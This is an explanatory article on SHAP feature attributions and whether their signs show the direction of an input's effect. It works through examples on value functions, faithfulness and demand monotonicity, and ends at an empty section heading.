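# Do SHAP Values Show the Direction of an Input's Effect?

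## What a SHAP value is and how it is computed

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It splits a prediction into one signed number per input. If a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age, blood pressure and other measurements, SHAP might give blood pressure +0.4 and age −0.1 for one patient, and different numbers for another. Many readers infer from the plus sign that a higher blood pressure would raise the predicted risk, which is true for some models but not others. Even when a higher blood pressure would raise the predicted risk, it may not raise the patient's actual risk.

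Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is a feature attribution method, where "feature" means an input. Such methods take a model $f$ and an example $x$ and give each input a number that represents its contribution to the output $f(x)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make assumptions, because each has to fix what to compare the example with. SHAP's main assumption is how to define the model's output when some of its inputs are unknown.

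### The Shapley formula

The arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what it earns together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953, and it became a central concept of the field, according to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's fair share is a weighted average of the difference in profit with and without that person, taken over every possible group of colleagues. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the employees and its output as the profit.

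Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in the subset $S$ are known. The rule that fixes $v(S)$ is the value function. The Shapley value of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when input $i$ joins the inputs already known. The inputs can be ordered in $d!$ ways, and in $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of them exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The fraction in front of the bracket is the share of such orderings. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set containing one other input, and 1/3 for the set containing both. So the formula gives the average change in output when $i$ is revealed, taken over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time.

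A small example shows the steps. Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area in square metres and its location (1 for the city centre, 0 for elsewhere):

$$\text{rent}=200+10\cdot\text{area}+4\cdot\text{area}\cdot\text{location}.$$

The model predicts a rent of 900 for the flat being explained, which is in the centre and has an area of 50 square metres. It predicts 500 for the comparison flat, which is in a suburb and has an area of 30 square metres. An unknown input takes the comparison flat's value. If only the area is known, the model predicts 700, the rent for a suburban flat of 50 square metres. If only the location is known, it predicts 620, the rent for a central flat of 30 square metres.

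| Order of adding the inputs | Change due to area | Change due to location |
|---|---|---|
| Area, then location | 700 − 500 = 200 | 900 − 700 = 200 |
| Location, then area | 900 − 620 = 280 | 620 − 500 = 120 |
| Average | 240 | 160 |

The two orders give different answers because the inputs interact. A square metre is worth more in the centre. The interaction adds 80 here, and whichever input comes last is credited with all of it, so averaging the two orders gives each input 40.

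The two averages add up to 400, which is exactly the gap between 900 and 500. This property is completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing),$$

where $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with no input known. It always holds, because within any one order the changes lead step by step from $v(\varnothing)$ to $f(x)$, and averaging over orders leaves their sum alone. Lundberg and Lee use the name local accuracy for it, and game theorists call it efficiency.

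Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an input missing from the example gets an attribution of zero. Consistency compares two models on the same example. If an input contributes at least as much in the new model as in the old one, whichever other inputs are present, its attribution must not fall. This condition doesn't involve raising the input, so it doesn't guarantee anything about direction, although it is easy to misread that way. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) add in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the attributions are unique only once $v$ has been chosen, and people choose it in several ways.

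### Three value functions

Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so an absent input needs some value. Here, $x_S$ denotes the known inputs of the example and $\bar S$ denotes the set of absent ones.

Baseline Shapley takes the absent values from a single reference example $b$, the baseline, as the rent calculation did:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal SHAP, also known as interventional SHAP, uses a whole set of examples, the background data. It draws the absent values from that set without regard to the known inputs, and averages the outputs:

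$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $X$ is a random background example. Conditional SHAP, or observational SHAP, averages only over values that go together with the known inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Chen and colleagues show that marginal SHAP equals the average of baseline Shapley over the background examples. In the rent model, suppose the background data consist of the suburban flat and a central flat of 70 square metres, for which the model predicts a rent of 1,180. With this larger flat as the baseline, area gets −280 and location gets 0. Averaging these with the earlier values of 240 and 160 gives −20 for area and 80 for location. They add up to 60, the difference between the prediction of 900 and the average background prediction of 840. Area now has a negative SHAP value although every extra square metre raises the rent in this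 model, so the sign of a SHAP value can differ from the sign of the slope.

When the location is known to be central, marginal SHAP fills in the area from both background flats and gets an average rent of 900. Conditional SHAP uses only the central background flat, which has 70 square metres, and gets 1,180. The two value functions agree when the inputs are independent of each other and usually differ when they are correlated. Conditional SHAP is harder to compute. When the area is known to be 50 square metres, no background flat matches exactly, so there is nothing to average over. The analyst has to decide which flats are similar enough to count, or fit a separate model of how the inputs vary together, and Chen and colleagues warn that such estimates are generally biased.

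### The linear case

For a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, marginal SHAP has a short closed form. Before input $i$ is known, its term contributes $\beta_i\mu_i$ on average, where $\mu_i$ is the input's mean in the background data. Afterwards it contributes $\beta_ix_i$. The other terms do not affect the difference, so every order gives the same result:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i).$$

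If rent rises by 10 per square metre and the average background flat has 60 square metres, then area has a SHAP value of −100 for a flat of 50 square metres and +200 for one of 80. Baseline Shapley gives the same values if the baseline is the mean of the background data. Under conditional SHAP, the formula does not hold in general when inputs are correlated.

### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME

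Three other attribution methods often appear beside SHAP in tests of direction. The simplest is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is the slope of the output in input $i$ at the example, with the other inputs held fixed. It describes only the effect of very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this limitation with a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is well above its value at 0. Gradients suit tree models even less, because a tree model's output is flat nearly everywhere and jumps at the split points.

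To get around flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the example, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance the input has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness, but it can divide the total differently from the Shapley formula. For the model $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an example at (1, 3), it gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the example. Baseline Shapley gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

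*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the example, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, but they often aren't slopes. With tabular data, the LIME software's default settings divide each continuous input into quartiles, so a coefficient describes the effect of being in a certain range (ages 37 to 48, say), not the effect of one more year.

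### How software estimates SHAP values

The exact formula needs $v(S)$ for every subset of the inputs. A model with 79 inputs has more than $10^{23}$ subsets, so software needs shortcuts.

KernelSHAP works with any model. It samples subsets of the inputs, computes $v(S)$ for each, and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from which inputs are present. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that the coefficients are the Shapley values when all subsets are included. When only a sample is used, the coefficients vary somewhat from run to run. KernelSHAP estimates marginal SHAP. The original paper can confuse readers on this point because it defines SHAP with the conditional expectation, then assumes independent inputs so that the algorithm can compute it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues,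 2020) lists KernelSHAP among the methods whose stated value function differs from the one they compute.

TreeSHAP, which computes SHAP values for decision trees and ensembles of them, has two versions. Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP exactly for a given set of background data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data and approximates conditional SHAP. Where a tree splits on an absent input, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. The approximation is rough because it depends on how the tree was built. Users may not notice which version they are using, because the SHAP Python package currently defaults to the interventional version if they supply background data and the path-dependent version otherwise.

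DeepSHAP approximates marginal SHAP values for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares a network's internal activations for the example with those for a baseline and passes the differences back layer by layer. DeepSHAP is fast, but the layer-by-layer rules introduce a systematic error.

"We computed SHAP values" can therefore mean several things. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to report the value function, the background data and the estimation method. A claim about direction is hard to check without these details.

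### Reading the plots

Most claims about direction rest on one of two plots, and both show many examples at once.

A beeswarm plot has one row per input, with one dot per example. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the input's value, by default blue for low and red for high. Dots pile up where many examples have similar SHAP values. The rows with the largest average absolute SHAP values come first. If the red dots lie to the right and the blue ones to the left, readers conclude that the input pushes predictions up. The *beeswarm plot* example in SHAP's documentation uses a model that predicts whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and concludes from the blue dots for age that young people are less likely to. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, likewise list the "direction of a feature's effect" among the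 things the plot displays. Their example is a mortality model for 14,407 Americans, in which men have higher SHAP values for sex than women. But a red dot and a blue dot in these plots represent two different people, who may also differ in every other input.

A dependence plot, or scatter plot, shows a single input in more detail. The horizontal axis shows the input's value, the vertical axis shows its SHAP value, and each dot is one example. Dots that rise from left to right are the usual evidence for a positive direction, and a bend in the pattern suggests a threshold. In a kidney disease model, Lundberg and colleagues saw the risk begin to climb at a systolic blood pressure of 125. The vertical axis uses the units of the model's output. For many classifiers these are log-odds, as in SHAP's *scatter plot* example, so a SHAP value of 0.5 does not mean a change of 0.5 in probability.

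If a model adds up a separate term for each input, each input's marginal SHAP value depends only on that input's value, so the dots fall on a thin curve. Vertical spread at a given value therefore means that the input interacts with others. Many people in the mortality data had a blood pressure of 180, but their SHAP values for it differed widely. Colouring the dots by age showed that this was because the model added more risk for that reading in younger people than in older ones.

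## What "direction" can mean

Readers of SHAP values often talk about direction. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Wang, Ragodos and colleagues reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They found directional readings in 75.4% of them. But "direction" can mean at least five things: the sign of the SHAP value, the local slope, the effect of a finite change, the direction of the SHAP curve, and a single direction over the whole data set. These can disagree even in a very simple model.

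Suppose a lender's model computes a credit score from income and debt, both in thousands of dollars:

$$f=2\cdot\text{income}-3\cdot\text{debt}.$$

The background data have a mean income of 50 and a mean debt of 20, so the average score is 40. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 gets a score of 50. The formula for linear models gives income a SHAP value of 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 and debt a SHAP value of −3 × (10 − 20) = +30. These add up to +10, the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

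In the table, $x_{-i}$ stands for the applicant's other inputs, which stay fixed, and the finite change is an increase of 5.

| Notion | Formula | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | $\phi_i(x)$ | −20 | +30 |
| Local slope | $\partial f/\partial x_i$ | +2 | −3 |
| Finite change | $f(x_i+5,\,x_{-i})-f(x)$ | +10 | −15 |
| Change along the SHAP curve | $\phi_i(x_i+5,\,x_{-i})-\phi_i(x)$ | +10 | −15 |
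| Average slope over the data | $\mathbb{E}[\partial f/\partial x_i]$ | +2 | −3 |

Both SHAP values have the opposite sign to everything below them.

### The sign of the SHAP value

The sign of a SHAP value depends on how the applicant compares with the background data. The score rises with income, and this applicant earns less than average, so income gets a negative value. The score falls with debt, and the applicant owes less than average, so debt gets a positive value. Although income's value is −20, earning less would lower the score by 2 points for every thousand dollars.

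In a linear model, one can check the sign of income's SHAP value by replacing the applicant's income with the average and running the model again. The score rises from 50 to 70, so the actual income lowered it by 20. This test can fail in models with interactions, because the Shapley formula also includes an input's effect when other inputs are still unknown.

Lecture slides from the Munich course Interpretable Machine Learning contain an example, a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals from humidity, temperature and wind speed. For one day it predicts 2,573 rentals, against an average of 4,515. The effect of revealing that day's humidity depends on what is already known:

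| Already known | Change when humidity is revealed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,635 − 4,515 = +120 | 1/3 |
| Temperature | 3,060 − 3,087 = −27 | 1/6 |
| Wind speed | 4,450 − 4,359 = +91 | 1/6 |
| Both | 2,573 − 2,623 = −50 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum, which is humidity's SHAP value, is about +34. But at that day's temperature and wind speed, the day's humidity gives a prediction 50 below the average over other humidity values. So a positive SHAP value does not even guarantee that the input's actual value raises this prediction compared with typical values.

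### Local slope and finite change

To test the local slope, one raises the input slightly, holds the others fixed, runs the model again and divides the change in output by the step. With a tree model, the step has to be large enough to cross a split point, or the result will usually be zero.

A more practical question is how a finite change affects the output, such as what the score would be if the applicant earned 45 instead of 40. Running the model at both values gives the answer. In a linear model, the effect of an increase always has the same sign as the slope, but in other models it may not. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, use a classifier that applies the logistic function to $x^2$, as an anomaly detector might if it flagged values far from zero on either side. At $x=-0.5$ the output is about 0.56. Raising $x$ to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, while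 raising it to 1 increases the output to 0.73. Whether raising $x$ from −0.5 raises the output therefore depends on how far $x$ rises, so a claim about a finite change should state the size of the change.

### The direction of the SHAP curve

The SHAP curve shows how an input's SHAP value changes as that input changes while the example's other inputs stay fixed. Wang and colleagues define the direction that SHAP implies by this change. They shift one input, recompute its SHAP value, and check whether the value went up or down.

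The applicant's SHAP value for income follows the curve $2(\text{income}-50)$, with income in thousands of dollars. Raising income from 40 to 45 raises the SHAP value from −20 to −10, which is still negative. The curve crosses zero at 50 only because that is the mean income in the background data. If that mean were 30, the SHAP value at an income of 40 would be +20, and the curve would still rise by 2 per thousand dollars.

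Outside linear models, the curve's slope can differ from the model's. Take the earlier rent model with the suburban flat of 30 square metres as the baseline. For a flat in the centre, each extra square metre adds 14 to the predicted rent, but the SHAP curve for area is

$$\phi_{\text{area}}=\tfrac12\cdot10\,(\text{area}-30)+\tfrac12\cdot14\,(\text{area}-30)=12\,(\text{area}-30).$$

In one of the two orders, area comes before location, so the formula uses the suburban price per square metre. The curve slopes in the right direction but understates the size of the effect. With marginal SHAP, the curve never slopes in the opposite direction to a monotone model's response, but this isn't guaranteed for other models.

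A dependence plot resembles a SHAP curve, but the two can differ in shape if the model contains interactions, because the other inputs may also change from one dot to the next.

### A single direction for the whole data set

The strictest claim about a whole data set is that the model is monotone in the input, meaning that raising the input never lowers the output for any example. A weaker claim is that the output rises on average. Economists and medical researchers have long reported an average marginal effect, which is the slope, or the effect of a fixed step in the input, averaged over all examples. An average of zero could mean that the model ignores the input, or that raising the input increases the output for half the examples and decreases it for the rest. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue against using a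 single average for a non-linear model and propose dividing the examples into groups and reporting an average for each.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-Table*, still describe each input's direction with a single number, but they also report how far to trust it. They select the inputs with the largest mean absolute SHAP values, then fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from them. The sign of each coefficient gives the input's direction. The regression's $R^2$, which they call fidelity, measures how well a linear function of those inputs fits the model's output.

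They also prove that importance and direction can come apart. Suppose a model's output is

$$f=a\bigl(X_1^2-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\bigr)+cX_2,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and $X_1$ is symmetric around zero. If $a$ is large, $X_1$ has the higher mean absolute SHAP value. Its regression coefficient is nevertheless exactly zero, because the output rises equally on both sides of zero.

In simulations with known effects, the regression gave the right sign for every input with a linear effect, but about 56% of the inputs that SHAP ranked highest had no clear direction. Results for random forests trained on real data varied. Fidelity was 0.976 for a power plant data set, where every selected input had a clear direction, and 0.398 for a bicycle rental data set, where 36% of the selected inputs had a confidence interval that included zero. Low fidelity is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify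 which examples respond differently.

### Why averaging signed SHAP values fails

A tempting shortcut is to average an input's SHAP values over many examples and read the sign of the result. Among the controversial claims that Wang and colleagues list from applied papers is a recommendation to choose features with positive mean SHAP values because they have positive effects. The linear case shows what is wrong with it. Over $n$ explained examples,

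$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\beta_i\bigl(x_i^{(k)}-\mu_i\bigr)=\beta_i\,(\bar x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the input's mean among the explained examples and $\mu_i$ is its mean in the background data. Both samples usually come from the same population, so the two means are nearly equal and the gap between them is noise. If the explained applicants have a mean income of 50.4, the average SHAP value for income is +0.8. If another sample has a mean of 49.6, it is −0.8. The model's slope is +2 either way.

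Non-linear models have the same problem. Swapping the example and the baseline reverses the sign of every baseline Shapley attribution but keeps its size, because the formula then takes the same steps in reverse. Marginal SHAP averages these attributions over the background examples. When an analyst explains those same examples, every pair occurs in both orders, so the attributions cancel and each input's average marginal SHAP value is exactly zero for any model. In the rent model with its two background flats, area gets −240 for the suburban flat and +240 for the central one.

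The average absolute value avoids the cancellation, but it has no sign. The correlation between an input's values and its SHAP values is a better guide to direction. In a linear model, this correlation is exactly +1 for a positive coefficient and −1 for a negative one. For example, four applicants with incomes of 30, 40, 60 and 70 have SHAP values for income of −40, −20, +20 and +40, which average zero but correlate perfectly with income.

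This correlation quantifies the colour pattern in a beeswarm plot and has the same limits. It compares different people, so a strong positive value can hide a small group for whom the output falls as the input rises. It is zero for the $X_1^2$ term above. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a slope of 0.002 would give the same +1 as a slope of 2.

### How close a model is to monotone

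Few trained models are exactly monotone unless their developers impose it, so it helps to measure how far they fall short. One measure is the largest drop in output that any increase in the input can cause:

$$D_i=\max_{x_{-i}}\;\max_{a\le b}\;\bigl[f(a,x_{-i})-f(b,x_{-i})\bigr].$$

It is zero if the output never falls. An exact maximum would require checking every combination of inputs. In practice an analyst can try a grid of values for each example in the data, which may miss the worst case. Another measure is the share of examples on which the output rises after a step of size $\delta$:

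$$P_i(\delta)=\Pr\bigl[f(X_i+\delta,\,X_{-i})>f(X)\bigr].$$

For tree models it is worth counting the examples with no change separately, because there can be many of them.

A credit model's score might dip by 0.1 points at an income of 60 for every applicant, so that $D_i$ is only 0.1. Another model's score might rise steadily with income for 99% of applicants but fall by 50 points for the rest, so that $P_i$ is 0.99 and $D_i$ is at least 50. Both models are nearly monotone in some sense, but only the first keeps the drop small for every applicant.

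Davydov and Zitikis (2017), in *Quantifying non-monotonicity of functions and the lack of positivity in signed measures*, add up all the drops instead of taking the largest. For a function $g$ of one variable on an interval from $a$ to $b$, their index of lack of increase is

$$\mathrm{LOI}(g)=\int_a^b \max\{-g'(t),\,0\}\,dt.$$

Dividing the total decrease by the total movement, up and down, gives a normalised index that is 0 for a function that never falls and 1 for one that never rises. Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi$, for instance, the sine function rises by 2 and then falls by 1, so its normalised index is 1/3. The cosine function rises by 1 and falls by 2, which gives 2/3. One can estimate the total decrease by cutting the interval into many small steps and adding up the decreases, for example in one applicant's predictions as income varies. The total also reflects repeated small dips, which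 the largest drop misses. A curve with a hundred separate dips of 0.1, each followed by a recovery, has a largest drop of 0.1 and a total decrease of 10.

### Measuring the response directly

Anyone who can run the model can measure its response to an input without SHAP. The four common ways to do so all describe the model rather than the outcomes it predicts, and each can hide part of that response.

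Finite differences are the simplest measure of direction. Scholbeck and colleagues call them forward marginal effects and prefer them to derivatives because they are easier to interpret. However, they use only the outputs at the two end points of a step. In the classifier based on $x^2$, the finite difference from −0.5 to 0.5 is zero, although the output falls and recovers on the way. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a measure of how non-linear the model is over the step. The software paper *fmeffects* (2023) describes this measure as a safeguard against reading a local change as a linear effect.

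An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, shows the whole path. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced it as a plot with one line per example. For example $k$, the line is

$$\mathrm{ICE}^{(k)}(z)=f\bigl(z,\,x_{-i}^{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $z$ runs over the input's range. Partial dependence, an older method, averages these lines:

$$\mathrm{PD}_i(z)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}f\bigl(z,\,x_{-i}^{(k)}\bigr).$$

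This is also the value function of marginal SHAP when only input $i$ is known.

Goldstein and colleagues show that averaging can hide opposing effects. They simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome fell by 5 per unit of $X_2$ when $X_3$ was negative and rose by 5 per unit otherwise, then trained a boosted tree model on them. The partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat, as if $X_2$ hardly mattered, but the ICE curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

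They found a milder version in a random forest trained on Boston house prices. On average, the predicted price of homes in a district changed little with the homes' age, perhaps falling slightly. But the ICE curves tended to rise in districts with large homes and fall in those with small ones.

ICE plots have practical drawbacks. With many examples, the lines overlap and can hide interesting curves, as *VINE* (2019) points out. Lines that start at different heights are also hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues suggest shifting them all to start from the same point. Differences between lines may also come from noise or overfitting rather than a real difference between patients, according to the review *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026).

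Both ICE and partial dependence can be unreliable when inputs are correlated, because moving one input alone can create combinations that never occur. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates this with 200 points scattered narrowly around the line $x_1=x_2$. Computing partial dependence at $x_1=0.3$ requires combining that value with every observed $x_2$, including values near 1. The training data contain no such combinations, and flexible models such as trees extrapolate unreliably.

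Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects or ALE, averages slopes only over examples that actually have an input value near $t$, then adds these averages up along the input's range:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_i(z)=\int_{z_0}^{z}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t,X_{-i})\;\Big|\;X_i=t\right]dt-\text{constant}.$$

Here $z_0$ is a value near the bottom of the range, and the constant centres the curve on zero. In practice the software divides the range into intervals. For each example in an interval, it computes the difference between the model's outputs at the interval's upper and lower ends, with the other inputs unchanged. It then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages. This needs no derivatives, so it also works for trees.

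ALE still averages slopes across examples, so the slopes of +5 and −5 in Goldstein and colleagues' simulation would cancel here too. The curve also joins slopes from different examples. If high earners differ from low earners in other ways, the ALE curve for income may not match how the prediction changes with income for any one person.

### Qualitative faithfulness

Potyka and colleagues turn the everyday reading of an attribution's sign into a formal requirement, which they call qualitative faithfulness. Let $s_i(x)$ be the score that a method gives input $i$ at example $x$. The method is locally faithful if, for each example, there is some distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that whenever $s_i(x)>0$ and $0<|z-x_i|<\varepsilon$,

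$$f(z,x_{-i})>f(x)\ \text{ if } z>x_i,\qquad f(z,x_{-i})<f(x)\ \text{ if } z<x_i.$$

For a negative score, both inequalities on $f$ are reversed. The method is globally faithful if the same holds at any distance. This definition requires nothing of $f$ when the score is zero, so a method that always returned zero would satisfy it. Potyka and colleagues fix this with a stronger version, in which a zero score requires the output to stay constant as the input changes.

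They prove that, for differentiable models, the gradient is always locally faithful and no locally faithful score can have the opposite sign. Global faithfulness is stricter. In the classifier based on $x^2$, no positive or negative score can be globally faithful at −0.5, because raising $x$ to 0 lowers the output, but raising it to 1 makes the output higher than it was at −0.5.

SHAP's sign fails even the local test in the credit model. Income has a SHAP value of −20, but a small raise increases the score. Debt fails in the same way. More generally, if an input has a non-zero coefficient in a linear model, the sign of its SHAP value passes the test only when the input's value is above its background mean.

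The failure follows from completeness. Suppose a model's score increases with both income and savings, and an applicant who is below average in both gets a below-average score. The attributions must add up to a negative number, so at least one of them must be negative. But a faithful method can't give either input a negative attribution, because the score rises with both. Therefore, no method that divides up the gap from the average prediction can be faithful for every model and every example.

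Potyka and colleagues also tested SHAP on logistic regression models, whose weights show the true direction of each input's effect. They ranked the inputs by weight and by SHAP value, then averaged the correlation between the two rankings over the test examples. The average was 0.166 for diabetes data, −0.073 for banknotes and 0.272 for breast cancer, while LIME's was at least 0.976 on all three. For one person in the diabetes data, body mass index had a weight of +2.855 but a SHAP value of −0.006. They attribute SHAP's results to its reliance on sampling and approximation. But exact SHAP values would probably also correlate poorly with the weights, because their signs depend on whether each input is above or below its mean.

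Qualitative faithfulness is different from demand monotonicity, a property that Sundararajan and Najmi discuss, although the paper equates them. Demand monotonicity requires that, if a model is increasing in an input, raising that input never lowers its attribution. Faithfulness instead constrains the attribution's sign. When the applicant's income rises from 40 to 45, its SHAP value rises from −20 to −10, which satisfies demand monotonicity but violates faithfulness at both incomes.

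## Why SHAP follows a monotone model

If a model's score never falls as income rises, an applicant's marginal SHAP value for income never falls as their income rises either, although it can be negative. The Shapley formula has this property, called demand monotonicity, as long as the values that stand in for absent inputs stay the same.

### Origin in cost sharing

Demand monotonicity comes from the economics of dividing a joint cost. Suppose several towns share a water network, the total cost depends on how much water each town demands, and a rule divides that cost among them. The rule is demand monotone if a town that demands more water never pays less, as long as the other towns' demands stay the same. Without this property, a town might cut its bill by ordering water it did not need. In machine learning, the quantities demanded correspond to input values, the total cost to the model's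 output, and each town's share of the cost to an input's attribution.

Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, worked out which rules have this property. They considered only additive rules, under which a participant's share of two costs combined is the sum of their shares of each, and required that a participant who never affects the cost pays nothing. Of these rules, only the random order methods satisfy both demand monotonicity and scale invariance, which means that changing units, such as from litres to gallons, does not alter the shares. Random order methods work like the Shapley formula, except that some orders may count for more than others.

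If every order has equal weight, the result is the Shapley-Shubik method. Sundararajan and Najmi show that baseline Shapley extends this method to any model and baseline. Integrated Gradients extends the Aumann-Shapley method, which Friedman and Moulin derive from scale invariance and average cost pricing. Average cost pricing means that every unit has the same price if the cost depends only on the total quantity. Friedman and Moulin also prove that no rule in their class satisfies both average cost pricing and demand monotonicity.

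Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that baseline Shapley is the only attribution method with demand monotonicity and four other properties, including scale invariance. Their proof applies results from cost sharing to machine learning. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that critics have objected to this step in Sundararajan and Najmi's proof about Integrated Gradients, because cost sharing and machine learning differ. But the guarantee about direction does not depend on uniqueness and has its own short proof.

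### The proof

In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen (2023) writes out the proof for baseline Shapley. Suppose $f$ never falls as input $i$ rises, whatever the other inputs are. Now suppose input $i$ rises from $x_i$ to $x_i+c$, where $c>0$, while the example's other inputs and the baseline $b$ stay fixed.

For each set $S$ of other known inputs, let $R$ be the remaining inputs, which take their baseline values. The bracket in the Shapley formula is then

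$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=f(x_i,\,x_S,\,b_R)-f(b_i,\,x_S,\,b_R).$$

The last term has input $i$ at its baseline value, so raising $x_i$ does not affect it. The bracket therefore changes by

$$\Delta_S=f(x_i+c,\,x_S,\,b_R)-f(x_i,\,x_S,\,b_R).$$

These two outputs differ only in input $i$, and the model never falls as that input rises, so $\Delta_S\ge 0$. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the brackets with positive weights $w_S$, which gives

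$$\phi_i(x_i+c,\,x_{-i})-\phi_i(x_i,\,x_{-i})=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,\Delta_S\;\ge\;0.$$

For a model that never rises with the input, every inequality points the other way, so the attribution never rises.

The sum also gives a lower bound on how much the attribution changes. When $S$ contains all the other inputs, $\Delta_S$ is the actual change in this example's prediction, and its weight is $1/d$. None of the other terms is negative, so if a raise increases an applicant's score by 5 points in a monotone model with ten inputs, the attribution for income rises by at least 0.5 points.

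Marginal SHAP averages baseline Shapley over the background examples $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(n)}$, so its change is

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl[\phi_i\bigl(x_i+c,\,x_{-i};\,b^{(k)}\bigr)-\phi_i\bigl(x_i,\,x_{-i};\,b^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Every term is at least zero, so the average is too. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this averaging preserves demand monotonicity. Therefore, if the model is increasing in an input and the background data stay the same, the SHAP curve for that input never falls. Conditional SHAP lacks this guarantee when inputs are correlated, because raising a known input also changes the values used for the absent ones.

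The result applies to exact values, such as those from interventional TreeSHAP. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP can still produce a small drop.

### Where the curve crosses zero

The proof says nothing about the sign of a SHAP value. In a linear model, the sign changes at the input's background mean, but this is not true in general. For a model with a single input, the SHAP value is

$$\phi(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

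so the curve crosses zero where the output equals the average prediction.

The model $f(x)=x^2$ is increasing over the range of the background values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its average prediction is (0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/4 = 3.5, so the SHAP curve crosses zero at $x=\sqrt{3.5}$, or about 1.87, rather than at the mean input of 1.5.

| Input | Output | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
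| 1.8 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | +5.5 |

An input of 1.8 is above the mean, and raising it would raise the output, yet its SHAP value is −0.26. This happens because the large output at 3 pulls the average prediction above the output at the mean input. A function that flattens out has the opposite effect. For $\sqrt{x}$ with background values of 0, 1, 4 and 9, the mean input is 3.5 but the SHAP value is zero at 2.25, so an input of 3 is below the mean and has a positive SHAP value.

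If inputs interact, the crossing point can also differ between examples. In the rent model with its two background flats, the SHAP curve for area is $13\cdot\text{area}-670$ for a flat in the centre and $11\cdot\text{area}-570$ for one in a suburb. The curves cross zero at about 51.5 and 51.8 square metres, although the mean area is 50.

If the model is increasing in an input and the input's value is above the baseline's, the Baseline Shapley attribution cannot be negative, because every bracket in the formula is at least zero. Marginal SHAP does not guarantee this because it averages over baselines on both sides of the input's value. For an input of 1.8 in the $x^2$ model, the baselines 0 and 1 give attributions of +3.24 and +2.24, while 2 and 3 give −0.76 and −5.76, so the marginal SHAP value is their average, −0.26.

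### Inferences the guarantee does not support

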